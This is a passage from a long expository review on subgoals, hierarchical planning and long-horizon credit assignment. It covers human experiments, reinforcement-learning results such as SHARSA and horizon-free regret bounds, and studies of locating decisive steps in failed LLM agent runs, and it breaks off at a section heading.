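To test the theory, Correa and colleagues recruited people online and analyzed data from the 806 who navigated well enough. Each person learned one of 30 networks of eight places, drawn at random from a much larger set. The places appeared on screen in a circle in random order, with only the links from the current place visible, so distance on the screen didn't show how far apart places were in the network. After 30 practice trips, participants answered questions such as which location they would visit along the way from A to B. Earlier studies had mostly used networks with an obvious bottleneck, where rival theories make the same predictions, but many of these networks had none.

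Correa and colleagues' theory, with the same kind of round-by-round search as in the example, predicted people's answers better than the other theories that derive subgoals from what an ideal planner would do, including those of Solway and colleagues and of Tomov and colleagues. A simpler rule, betweenness centrality, did better still. It ranks each place by how often it lies on the shortest route between two others. In the river town, the bridge lies on the shortest route for 9 of the 21 possible pairs, the market and the school for 8 each, and the other places for none.

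People may use something like this rule as a shortcut, because finding the ideal subgoals by brute force takes more computation than solving the task without them. But computing betweenness exactly is also a lot of work, since it requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places. The researchers showed that people were not simply naming the places they had visited most, but how they choose is still an open question.

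The experiment is better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about whether they choose any, because the instructions suggested that setting subgoals might help. It also relies on people's own reports. When a trip had several equally short routes, participants had taken one through their stated subgoal 75.4% of the time, compared with the 70.5% expected if they chose among those routes at random. The difference is reliable but small. People who named a subgoal more often also took somewhat shorter routes in practice.

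### Brain signals when a subgoal moves

Researchers can use brain recordings to detect subgoals without asking people about them. The method uses prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual reward that drive Q-learning. A flat learner has prediction errors only about the final reward. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the learner also gives itself an internal reward for reaching a subgoal, so that it can learn the steps that lead there. It should therefore have a prediction error when a subgoal unexpectedly gets nearer or farther away, even if the distance to the final goal stays the same.

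Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two kinds of error with a video game. The player steers a truck to a package and then takes the package to a house. On some trips, the package jumps to a new place. Suppose it starts 3 units from the truck and 7 from the house, and lands 5 units from each. The whole trip is still 10 units long, so a flat learner has no prediction error, but the package is now 2 units farther from the truck.

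Nine people played while the researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp. The signal dipped more when the package jumped farther away without lengthening the trip than when a jump changed neither distance. The dip resembled one that earlier studies had found after disappointing rewards, although it came later. Another 30 people played in a scanner. The anterior cingulate cortex, a region that other researchers had connected with bad news about rewards, was more active when the setback to the subgoal was bigger. In a smaller study of 14 people, activity rose in the right nucleus accumbens, which often responds to good news, when the package jumped closer. All these signals came when the package moved, before the player reached it.

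The players might have enjoyed picking up packages, in which case a flat learner would show the same signals. To check, Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues gave 22 other people a choice between two packages on each trip. Their choices depended strongly on the length of the whole trip and hardly at all on how soon they would reach the package.

In a further test by Diuk and colleagues, 28 people gambled in a scanner. On each of 120 rounds, a player chose one of two casinos, saw how many points were needed to win there, and played two of its four slot machines. The second machine's result completed the round, so it could be worse than expected for the machine and better than expected for the casino at once. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that includes the nucleus accumbens, tracked both kinds of prediction error.

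These studies support the idea that people treat a task as having levels, but they are studies of learning rather than planning. Botvinick and Weinstein count them as support for hierarchical learning without a model, which is in the lower left cell of their table along with the resource gatherers. Abstract planning also requires people to predict where a large step will take them. The evidence that they can do this comes from the experiments with towns and subways, in which people chose routes they had never travelled.

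### Searching move by move, and not searching

Much of the research on human planning does not involve subgoals. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes tree search as the main framework in the field. In tree search, a person imagines each available action, then each action that could follow, and so on. The full tree soon grows too large to search, so people have to cut it down. In one task, players moved through a network in which each move won or lost money, and the best route sometimes began with a large loss. Players tended to stop considering routes that looked unpromising, which researchers call pruning. The same players also divided the task into smaller parts.

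Four-in-a-row, a larger relative of noughts and crosses played on a board of 4 by 9 squares, has about 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. A computer model that searches single moves, always extending the most promising line and pruning weak ones, predicts people's moves well. Better players look further ahead. This is flat planning, like AlphaGo's, but the model scores each position by only a few features, such as three pieces in a row, so it uses state abstraction without temporal abstraction. Chess players do something similar when they remember positions as small patterns of pieces. Researchers still disagree about how much of a chess expert's advantage comes from recognizing patterns and how much from deeper search, and Kuperwajs and colleagues note that nobody yet has a detailed theory of how people plan in chess.

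People also act without planning. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, studied this with a two-step game. Each first choice usually leads to one particular pair of options but occasionally leads to the other pair, and the second choice may pay money. If a player wins after an unusual transition, a learner without a model repeats the first choice because it paid off, while a planner switches because the other first choice is more likely to lead back to the winning option. People use a mixture of both strategies.

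Later work has made this result harder to interpret. Some researchers argue that a clever form of learning without a model can look like planning in this game, and others that planning with a mistaken idea of the rules can look like habit. In one theory that combines planning and habit, people search a few steps ahead and then rely on habit to judge how good the resulting situation is. For example, a commuter might plan as far as the ring road and trust her feeling that the trip usually works out from there. The theory accounts for people planning less deeply under time pressure and relying more on habit as they practise.

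Subgoals are therefore one of several ways people save effort. Most of the laboratory tasks have been very small, and participants learned them quickly. The towns and networks described here had about ten places, and an average journey on the invented subway took five or six steps. Subgoals should matter more as tasks grow, because dividing a longer plan into parts saves more computation, but few experiments have measured how people plan tasks that take weeks.

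### What happens to the muscles

Premise 2 also implies that people leave muscle commands out of their plans, and the speed of mental simulation is one reason to believe this. Kuperwajs and colleagues review studies in which brain recordings show two processes when people mentally step through a series of situations. The slow one, probably the one people are conscious of, takes about 800 milliseconds per step. The fast one has 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps. Imagining all 36,000 time steps of the hour's drive to work would take eight hours with the slow process and at least 24 minutes with the fast one. Planning would take even longer because it means comparing several versions of the drive.

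Merel, Botvinick and Wayne (2019), in *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines*, review evidence that the nervous system controls movement in layers, with lower layers that can work partly on their own. In the 1960s, physiologists in Moscow disconnected the upper part of a cat's brain and applied a steady electric current to a small region of the midbrain. The cat walked on a moving treadmill, and with a stronger current it trotted and then galloped. The current carried no instructions for individual muscles. Circuits in the spinal cord generated the pattern and timing of the steps, so the layers above them can make the animal walk faster with something close to a single command.

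In a subway experiment with 127 people, Tomov and colleagues found that participants moved faster in the direction they had practised than in reverse, even within the same cluster of stations. They suggest that frequent repetition had joined the key presses into units. Moves between clusters were slower still. The advantage for practised moves is consistent with habit, and the slowdown between clusters is consistent with planning, so participants seem to have relied on both.

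This matters for the comparison with machines because people may well learn the lower layers by trial and error. A child learning to walk gets thousands of attempts, and each fall comes within seconds of the mistake. Premise 2 requires only that people use abstract planning where attempts are few and results come late.

### Steps that people inherit

The experiments also don't rule out that people do little long-term planning. A student who finishes school, applies to university and starts a PhD may be doing what her friends and teachers did, and taking each step when an institution offers it, even though her path looks like a decade-long plan. On this view, most apparent long-term planning is socially learned behaviour that doesn't involve comparing imagined futures.

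The laboratory work doesn't rule this out. Participants planned for seconds or minutes, and their goals were at most a few steps away. But they had nobody to copy when they put the bus stop at the bottleneck, so people can find useful subgoals on their own, at least on a small scale. People can also plan with steps they inherited. Balaguer and colleagues' participants learned their subway lines from the experimenters and then used them to plan journeys. Russell accepts that people get most of their large steps from their culture, and his argument depends only on people choosing and combining these steps by thinking ahead.

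For decisions such as careers, it is hard to tell from people's behavior whether they are planning or imitating others, since both accounts predict that the student will apply to university. If the usual path disappeared, a planner would work out another route to the same goal, while an imitator would have to wait for someone new to follow. If imitation explains most of what people do, a machine could learn the same large steps by copying them, without being able to find subgoals for itself.

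## Why long horizons are hard for flat trial and error

Premise 3 of the argument is that flat trial and error does not cope with long tasks. Exploration and credit assignment are two of the reasons. A learner can also go wrong even with all the experience it needs, because it learns its estimates from other estimates and passes on their errors. These three difficulties grow with the length of the task at very different rates, and only some of the remedies involve subgoals.

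### A lock with 20 steps

Imagine a lock with 20 steps and two buttons at each step. The correct button moves the player to the next step, and the wrong one sends her back to the start. The only reward comes when the lock opens. A player who presses at random gets through all 20 steps with probability

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

so she needs about a million attempts on average. Most attempts are short, since half of them end at the first press, and the total comes to about 2.1 million presses. Each extra step doubles the number of attempts. With 40 steps she would need about a trillion.

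A second player writes down her mistakes. If the left button fails at step 7, the right button must be correct there, so she makes at most one mistake per step. She opens the lock after at most 20 failures and 230 presses. With a 40-step lock, she would fail at most 40 times.

The second player is as flat as the first, since she still chooses one button at a time. The exponential number of attempts therefore comes from undirected exploration, not from flatness alone. Simple learning programs often behave like the first player. If all of a Q-learner's estimates start at 0, they don't change until the lock first opens, so it keeps pressing at random. Many algorithms avoid this by adding a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions, which makes them test the neglected buttons early.

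Notes help the player only if the lock gives her feedback along the way. Suppose it accepts all 20 presses and only then opens or stays shut. The best she can do is try the combinations one by one, which takes about 524,000 attempts on average. Subgoals would not help either, because she cannot tell a half-correct sequence from a wrong one.

The notes are also useful only if the player recognizes each step when she returns to it, which is easy with 20 steps. A driver never meets exactly the same traffic twice, so she has to judge which earlier situations are similar to the present one.

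### One action among 10,000

Now suppose the learner does try the right actions. A task has 10,000 actions, and each adds independent random noise with a variance of 1 to the final score. The variance of the score is then 10,000, so scores typically differ from their average by about 100 points. One action is worth 1 point more than its alternative. To detect this difference, the learner can run the task many times with each option and compare the average scores.

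Statisticians have a rule of thumb for the number of trials this takes:

trials of each alternative ≈ 16 × variance / effect²

The difference between two averages of n trials has a variance of 2 × variance / n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard deviation of that difference, and 2 × 2.8² is about 16. For the task with 10,000 actions, the rule gives

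16 × 10,000 / 1² = 160,000 trials of each alternative

A commuter who made 250 trips a year would need 1,280 years to compare two ways of leaving the house.

If the learner gets a score at the end of each 100-step segment, only 100 actions add noise to it, and the number falls to 16 × 100 = 1,600. Subgoals help with credit assignment because they let the learner evaluate its actions partway through the task. But each segment's score has to reflect what matters later. If a traveller leaves her wallet at home but reaches the station quickly, a score based only on her arrival would not count the mistake against her.

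However, the number of trials needed grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Researchers at OpenAI argued this in 2018 about their program for Dota 2. If exploration is good, they reasoned, the variance of the learner's updates should grow in proportion to the length of the game, so proportionally more samples should cancel it out. This matches the calculation, in which doubling the number of actions doubles the number of trials. The learner also doesn't need fresh trials for every action. It can vary all 10,000 actions at random, then sort the same scores by what it did at step 1, again by what it did at step 2, and so on.

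But each trial also gets longer, so the total number of actions grows with the square of the task's length. A task of 100 actions needs 160,000 actions for each alternative, and a task of 10,000 needs 1.6 billion. That may be feasible for a program that plays thousands of simulated games at once, but not for a person or a robot that has to carry out every trial in real time.

A learner can also score a segment itself by estimating how good its situation is at the end. Q-learning does this after every action. Scoring this way removes most of the noise from later actions, but the learner then depends on its own estimates being right.

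### Errors that build up

Q-learning corrects each estimate toward a target that contains another estimate, so errors pass from state to state. Suppose a program estimates the number of steps left to a goal, and each estimate settles 0.1 below its target. One step from the goal the error is 0.1. Ten steps away it is 1, and a thousand steps away it is 100. The true values of two actions often differ by only a step or two, so unless their errors happen to match, the program can no longer tell which action is better.

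Taking the highest estimate adds an upward error. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. The program passes this excess back to the previous state, where it again takes the larger of two faulty estimates. If every state has its own table entry, these errors shrink toward zero with endless repetition. A neural network adjusts its estimates for many states at once, and in practice some error remains.

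Park, Frans and colleagues (*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, 2025) measured the build-up on longer versions of the lock, with 256 to 4,096 steps. They removed the exploration problem by giving the learner data that covered both buttons equally at every step. The learner lost one point per press until the lock opened. One network learned from estimates one step ahead. Another added up the actual rewards for 64 steps before using an estimate, which cut the chain of estimates in the longest lock from 4,096 links to 64.

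Both networks matched their targets about equally well, but the one-step network's estimates were much further from the true values. Its errors grew with distance from the end of the lock, and its success rate fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little.

A learner that looks further ahead adds up more actual rewards and takes in more of their noise, and one that waits for the final score faces the full 160,000-trial problem. Methods that adjust the policy directly rely less on chains of estimates but are noisier. In *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, a blog post, Seohong Park, first author of the lock study, argues that most of the large practical successes of reinforcement learning come from methods that learn from fresh trials of the current policy. He says a robot would need more than several months to collect as many fresh trials as developers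 use to train a language model this way, with a person standing by to reset it. So errors in chains of estimates matter most where new trials are hard to collect and a learner has to reuse old experience.

### A billion transitions and eight cubes

Park and colleagues then tested whether enough data would overcome the problem on four harder simulated robot tasks, most of which take more than 1,000 time steps. In one, a robot arm moves eight cubes into a given arrangement. In two others, the arm solves a puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, where pressing a button also switches its neighbours. In the last, a humanoid robot walks through a very large maze.

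The programs learned only from recordings of scripted behaviour, in which the arm moved random cubes or pressed random buttons and the humanoid walked to random places. The largest datasets had a billion transitions (records of one time step), about 1,000 times the usual amount. Park and colleagues also gave the programs exact positions instead of camera images. These choices made it unlikely that a failure was due to poor exploration, scarce data or trouble interpreting images.

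None of the four standard flat methods the researchers tested could solve all four tasks, and all four scored 0 on the eight-cube task at every dataset size. The same methods did well with two cubes or 16 buttons, so the recordings were good enough to learn from. The researchers then tried nine other changes to the best of these methods, including different network designs, larger batches and five times as much training. They also enlarged the network by a factor of 35, to 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train. Some changes helped on some tasks, but none worked on all of them.

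Shortening the horizon helped much more. One way to do this is to look further ahead when learning values, as in the 64-step lock. Another is to split the policy into two levels, where an upper network chooses a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and a lower network chooses the motor commands to reach it. SHARSA, the researchers' own method, does both. The table gives the average success rates after training on a billion transitions.

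| | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat imitation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flat value learning, one step ahead | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Flat value learning, 25 or 50 steps ahead | 0% | 71% | 36% |
| Imitation with subgoals | 27% | 5% | 4% |
| SHARSA | 21% | 96% | 71% |

The methods in the second and third rows use the same network and the same kind of flat policy, and differ only in how far ahead they look. Looking further ahead more than doubled the score on both puzzles. In the maze, after a million rounds of training, it raised the score from 5% to 82%, compared with 48% for SHARSA. Much of the apparent weakness of flat learning therefore comes from learning from estimates one step ahead.

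On the cube tasks, by contrast, no flat method scored at all. Park and colleagues suggest that long horizons also make the policy itself hard to learn. Even with perfect values, a network has to learn which motor command suits each combination of current situation and goal, and this relationship gets more complicated as the goal gets farther away.

Subgoals did not solve the cube task either. SHARSA reached one of the five test arrangements 99% of the time and the others at most 6%. Its average success rate was also higher with 100 million transitions (36%) than with a billion (21%). Park and colleagues say that two levels reduce the build-up of error but do not eliminate it. In his blog post, Park puts the present limit of Q-learning at roughly 100 "semantic decision steps", apparently meaning meaningful choices rather than motor commands.

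### Building long estimates from halves

Adding up 50 rewards at a time divides the length of the chain by 50, but a task 50 times longer makes the chain as long as it was before. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) tests a method whose chain grows far more slowly. If it takes 30 steps to get from home to the station and 40 from the station to the office, the office is at most 70 steps from home. A learner can therefore estimate the length of a long route by adding its estimates for the two parts. If it always splits routes in half, ten rounds of splitting reduce a 1,024-step route to single steps.

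Always choosing the split that looked best would have favoured overly optimistic estimates, so the method picked split points at random from the recorded route, with only a mild preference for the better ones. On the 20-button puzzle it succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 19% for learning one step ahead and 47% for learning from complete recorded routes. The researchers left out the eight cubes because no method without subgoals had made any progress on them.

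Random splits can still be very uneven. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, split each route at its midpoint and train the estimates for short pieces before the estimates for longer pieces that depend on them. On locks of 256 to 2,048 steps, their method's errors stayed almost flat, while those of two other methods, one of them a version of the method in *Transitive RL*, rose rapidly. When Jeon and Lee reversed the order of training, success in the maze fell from 93% to 18%.

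The resulting policy is flat because the midpoints are used only during training. On five of the hardest tasks, it averaged 64%, compared with 55% for SHARSA, the best method with subgoals. But SHARSA did better on the cube tasks, scoring 74% to 37% with four cubes and 15% to 5% with eight. Jeon and Lee point out that the cube tasks are shorter than the maze, so length cannot be the only difficulty. Their method also assumes that an action always has the same effect in the same state, which is not true in real traffic.

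One reason for the trouble with cubes may be that a distant goal reveals little about what to do next. Suppose an arm has to move three cubes into place, and the recordings show all six possible orders equally often. Someone who knows only the final arrangement has a one in three chance of guessing which cube the arm will pick up first, but seeing the table after one move would make the answer certain. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) prove more generally, in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, that the information a future state gives about the present action can only stay the same or shrink as that state moves further into the future.

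One experiment gave trained policies a perfect planner, which always supplied a subgoal a short, fixed distance ahead, and varied only how far away the goals had been in training. Policies trained by imitation performed much worse when their training goals had been farther away, even though the test goals were just as near. These networks had learned to respond mostly to the present situation and largely ignore the goal. Policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less, because estimated values gave them a second source of information about which action to take. A good planner is therefore not enough if the policy pursuing its subgoals has learned mainly from distant goals.

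### When length costs almost nothing

Theorists have asked whether long tasks must be harder, and Park and colleagues mention their work as a reason for hope. The usual measure is regret, which is how much less total reward a learner gets over all its attempts than it would have by following the best policy from the start. *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019) shows that if the total reward in each attempt has a fixed limit, the main part of the regret no longer grows with the horizon, apart from logarithms. Zihan Zhang, Xiangyang Ji and Simon Du proved in 2021 that a practical algorithm can make the whole regret depend on the horizon only through its logarithm, which doubles when the horizon goes from a thousand steps to a million.

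The next step was to remove the horizon altogether. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) contains the first reasonably efficient algorithm whose regret does not depend on the horizon, though its regret grows steeply with the number of states. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, improved this to

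regret ≈ √(SAK) + S⁸A³

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and K the number of attempts, leaving out constants and logarithms. With enough attempts, the first term dominates, and it matches the best possible result for a problem with only one decision per attempt.

This result differs from the task with 10,000 noisy actions because total reward is limited. In that task, every extra action added noise to the score. If the score always lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 0.25, so by the rule of 16, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes at most 16 × 0.25 / 0.01² = 40,000 trials of each alternative, however long the task is. Long attempts can also help, because a learner that passes through the same few states many times collects more data about each one.

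The proofs also assume that the number of states is finite, and that the learner always knows which state it is in and what the reward function is. The learner must get many attempts, with starting points drawn in the same way each time. An action taken in a given state must also have the same probabilities of leading to each next state at step 5 as at step 5,000. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues note that if these probabilities can change from step to step, a penalty that grows with the square root of the horizon is generally unavoidable, because the learner has more to find out in a longer task.

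The second term in the formula is also enormous. For a problem with 20 states and two actions, about the size of the small lock, S⁸A³ is roughly 205 billion. A learner can lose at most one point per attempt, so the guarantee is uninformative until the learner has made more than 205 billion attempts. The player with the notebook needs at most 20 failures. The guarantee has to cover every problem of that size, including highly random ones, so it is much looser than a guarantee for this lock alone would need to be.

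Both terms also grow with the number of states, which matters more for the robot tasks. If eight different cubes can each stand in any of 20 places, there are about 5 billion arrangements, before counting the position of the arm. No program could visit them all often enough to keep a separate record of each, so it has to use a neural network that generalizes from one arrangement to another. The proofs do not cover such networks, and errors in their estimates built up in the long locks.

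## Rare decisive moments and open-ended settings

A guarantee that holds only after 205 billion attempts doesn't help someone who gets one attempt. Premise 3 of the argument is partly about such cases, where a decisive moment seldom recurs. Whether flat trial and error does worst in them depends on how much a single decision can matter and on what a learner can use when it cannot repeat the decision.

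### How much one decision can matter

The natural measure of how much a choice matters is the gap in expected outcome between the best action and the others. Suppose a chess player has a 90% chance of winning after the best move and an 88% chance after another sensible one. The gap is 2 percentage points, so the choice hardly matters. If the other move loses her queen and leaves her a 10% chance, the gap is 80 points.

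The size of the gap depends on which other actions count. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car on an empty, straight road. The moment seems unimportant, but a sudden turn of the wheel would send the car into a wall. If the comparison is with the worst action, every second of driving is decisive. If it is with the second-best action, almost no second is, because turning the wheel by a slightly different amount works nearly as well. The article suggests giving more weight to plausible actions, perhaps based on how the agent currently behaves. One way to write this is

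gap(s) = Q(s, a*) − Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

where a* is the best action in state s, π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and the sum runs over all its actions. On the empty road, nearly all the weight is on driving straight, so the gap is close to zero.

Researchers who use such measures sometimes fix the share of decisive states by hand. In *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020), for example, the critical states are simply the top 10%. But for a task that ends in success or failure, arithmetic limits how many steps can matter. Let V be the agent's chance of success given everything that has happened so far, and let p be its chance at the start. V moves up or down at each step and ends at 1 or 0. If V is always the true probability, its changes at different steps are uncorrelated, so the sum of their squares averages out to the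 variance of the final outcome:

average of Σ (change in V)² = p(1 − p) ≤ 0.25

A step that changes the chance of success by 10 percentage points or more adds at least 0.1² = 0.01 to this sum. Runs can therefore average at most 25 such steps, whether they have 100 steps or 10 million. In a task with 10,000 steps, that is at most one step in 400. The limit covers only actions that the agent might take. A move that never occurs to the agent doesn't affect V, however much it would have helped.

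### A blunder, a career, a hire and a typing error

A chess blunder has a large gap, but it isn't rare and its damage appears within a few moves, so trial and error works well. A program can play millions of games, and even a club player loses her queen often enough to learn to check for it.

People rarely choose a career, and the results are slow to appear. The gap in value between the options may also be large, but nobody can observe it, because each person lives through only one of them. People can change careers later, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks at the age of twenty.

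A founder making a first hire faces the same problem over a shorter time. Suppose the company has a 60% chance of surviving for three years with one candidate and a 50% chance with the other. The founder finds out whether the company survived, but hundreds of later decisions and the economy also affected its survival.

Planning in large steps would not have prevented the typing error, in which an engineer who means to clear a test database types the name of the live one, which differs by a single character. The engineer's plan was fine, and the mistake was in a detail that an abstract plan leaves out. The gap in outcome between typing the right name and the wrong one is enormous, but it depends on the company's equipment. With a recent backup, the same error takes half an hour to fix. Engineers can often remove a decisive moment of this kind without anyone having to learn anything.

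Premise 3 is therefore strongest for decisions like choosing a career or hiring someone, where people get few attempts and the results are slow and noisy.

### Eight hundred years

The rule of 16 shows how slowly a founder would learn from her own hires. The outcome is yes or no at roughly even odds, so its variance is about 0.25. To tell a 50% option from a 60% option, she needs

16 × 0.25 / 0.1² = 400 trials of each

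or 800 hires in all. At one such decision a year, that takes 800 years.

That number is what it takes to detect the difference reliably, but the founder only has to choose an option. If she tries each option once, picks the one that did better, and tosses a coin when they tie, she picks the better option 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. After ten trials of each, which take twenty years, she is right about two-thirds of the time.

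The number of trials needed also falls with the square of the gap between the options. Telling a 20% option from an 80% option takes only about 16 × 0.16 / 0.6² ≈ 7 trials of each, or 14 years at one trial a year. So a learner needs fewer repetitions when a moment is more decisive, which weakens the argument a little. Trial and error does worst on choices with a moderate gap, large enough to matter but too small to stand out from the noise.

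A founder whose first ten employees were honest can't tell from them alone whether the chance of hiring a thief is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. More generally, Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that, without assumptions about how the probabilities behave, no method can reliably estimate the chance of an outcome that has not occurred yet to within a given percentage. A person or machine that prepares sensibly for such outcomes is relying on knowledge from outside the sample.

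### What people use in place of repetition

One source of that knowledge is a model of causes. *From T mazes to Labyrinths*, a paper from the field of organizational learning, describes learners who credit an action before any payoff arrives if it leads to a state they believe is a step toward the goal. For example, a founder who believes that investors will want to see a prototype can judge an engineer after three months by the state of the prototype. If one kind of engineer finishes it 80% of the time and another 20%, she needs 7 trials of each instead of 400. But this works only if she is right about what investors want.

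A Q-learner also assigns value to intermediate steps, but it usually starts with no estimate of what a prototype is worth and has to learn this from companies that have already succeeded or failed, while the founder already has a belief about it.

People also rely on testimony. A founder can learn from other founders' experience by asking about their first hires. Russell makes the broader point that people inherit most of their large steps from their culture. The founder's sample may be badly skewed, though, because founders whose companies failed are less likely to be around to give advice.

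Analogy lets people use their own experience of other situations. A founder who has never hired an engineer may be able to draw on having chosen a flatmate or a project partner. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* discusses a theory by Plonsky and colleagues in which people choose whatever worked best in the most similar past situations. This can leave them with very little data. In one repeated gamble, a risky option occasionally lost 10 points. By the 64th round, someone following this rule who had seen no recent loss would have about 44 similar rounds to go on. Someone who had just seen a loss would have fewer than five, and would probably give the rare loss too little weight.

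Finally, people analyse single failures. *Against RL*, an essay from Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, describes a developer whose new feature few customers use. The developer rules out the explanations that customers didn't want it or found it confusing, because they had liked a prototype. Perhaps the finished version ran more slowly than the prototype. The developer then asks what caused that and how to plan differently next time. In the essay's words, "I know what updates not to make." A flat learner would receive one low score for the whole launch and make every action in it slightly less likely, including the sensible prototype test.

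The essay is a thought experiment and has no data on how often such explanations are right. Organizations have the same difficulty with accidents and other rare events. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) describe how organizations study each event in great detail and also learn from events that nearly happened, but warn that neither practice guarantees valid conclusions.

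### People also choose badly

The economist Steven Levitt used coin tosses to test how well people make one-off decisions. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016) describes a website where undecided people could toss a virtual coin. In about a year, it recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job. Heads usually meant making a change.

Two months later, 63% of survey respondents had done what the coin indicated, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For important decisions, such as leaving a job or a partner, the figure was 56%. Six months after the toss, people whose coin had indicated a change in an important decision were happier on average than those whose coin had indicated no change. For minor decisions, such as dyeing their hair, the two groups' happiness did not measurably differ.

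If people judged these decisions well, someone torn between two options should be about equally happy with either. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about large changes. The participants were mostly young, male and well educated, many followed his popular writing, and they reported their own happiness. The coin also changed only a small share of the important decisions, so the estimates for most individual questions are imprecise. Still, the result suggests that planning and causal reasoning did not lead these people to the better choice, so a machine could match them without handling one-off decisions perfectly.

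### A thousand copies

Levitt got his answer by collecting thousands of one-off decisions from different people. A widely used AI system could do the same. If 1,000 copies each face one such decision a year and share the results, they make 800 decisions in about ten months.

The calculation assumes results arrive immediately. If the founder has to wait three years to find out whether a hire worked out, the copies need nearly four years. The copies also have to make similar decisions under similar conditions without interfering with one another, but a thousand start-ups that all try to hire the same kind of engineer will drive up salaries. The test also causes about 40 additional companies to fail, because 400 copies have to take the 50% option instead of the 60% one.

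A learner that generalizes may not need 800 copies of the same decision. A company's first hire resembles its second, and hires at other companies, so a system can learn how much a reference or a previous job usually predicts about a hire and apply this to a new candidate. Language models also have an advantage because they are trained on many people's accounts of hiring. These methods resemble human analogy and testimony and share their weaknesses. A system may group decisions that look alike but turn out differently, and copies of one system probably make the same mistakes.

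So the 800-year figure applies to a lone learner that treats each decision as new. For a system that pools experience and generalizes from it, the hard cases are decisions unlike any in that experience, or decisions whose results come too late to use.

### Recognizing the moment afterwards

Analyzing a single failure assumes that a careful reader of the record can see where things went wrong. In some cases this is easy. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a program that was looking something up on the web and, at its third step, followed a link to the wrong page, which was about a 2007 film called *The Chair*. Its later steps took it further off course.

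Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested how well such readings match what happened. They ran an agent, a language model that can issue computer commands, eight times on each of 150 real software problems. It succeeded every time on 77 problems and never on 28, so chance and choice visibly affected the outcome in only the other 45. They then took 47 failed runs from 21 of the problems, rebuilt the state of the computer at various points in each run, and restarted the agent many times from each point. The share of restarts that succeeded gives a direct estimate of V. They define the decisive step as the one where V falls most.

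Four of OpenAI's models, including GPT-6 Astra, then read each failed run and tried to identify the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step, and at 66% of the steps they named, the agent's chance of success did not fall. GPT-6 Astra also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. A person with a software background who read the same transcripts was more careful about successful runs, but the chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 steps the researchers checked from that person's answers. Restarting the agent at the step identified from the measurements raised its expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting it where a model had placed the mistake lowered it slightly.

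Many runs also had no single turning point, and the agent's chances fell over several steps. About two-thirds of the models' labels were on runs in which no step accounted for half of the total loss.

This weakens both premise 3 and the case for human reasoning. If decisive moments are hard to find even afterwards, people can't reliably save their careful planning for them. The same difficulty makes other tests of failure analysis hard to interpret. In *FALAT* (2026), the best program named the failing step in 46.0% of algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones. But such tests score a program by its agreement with someone's judgment, and Shen and colleagues found that judgments often point to the wrong place. The developer in Elicit's essay would have to fix the slow feature and launch it again to know whether the explanation was right.

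### Ways round long-term credit assignment

In a 2022 interview, Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, asked how a learner can connect an action to an outcome that it feels a month later, and said that current AI systems couldn't do it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that reinforcement learning algorithms mostly can't when they start from scratch. But he doubted that powerful AI needs this ability, and listed three ways round it:

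- People or other AI systems tell the learner which actions were useful, for example by scoring each part of a long task.
- The trainers supervise the system's reasoning instead of its results.
- The trainers don't bother with credit assignment at all. They train the system to predict data on a task so hard that it may have to develop general intelligence to do well, including whatever people use for long-term planning.

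Shah added that people don't do their long-term planning by trial and error either. His third way resembles how companies train language models on text before any reinforcement learning. His first way depends on the quality of the judge, and the results of Shen and colleagues are a reason for caution.

In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took failed runs of a small language model and had a stronger one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, propose alternative actions at each step and score them along with the original. Where the original scored badly and an alternative scored well, the researchers substituted the alternative and let the small model finish the task. They used the step for training only if the task now succeeded. On 103 research questions, the small model's score rose from about 36% to 49.5%, although this training covered only 16% of the steps.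 Training based on the stronger model's scores at every step, without checking them, did at least 5 points worse.

*TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a step in a successful run was necessary by deleting it, along with any later steps that depend on it, and replaying the rest. If the run still succeeds, the step was unnecessary. This test can't identify the value of looking something up, because a recorded run continues the same way whether or not the agent had the information. *TrajEvolve* therefore treats all lookup steps as necessary.

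### Dividing the credit within a run

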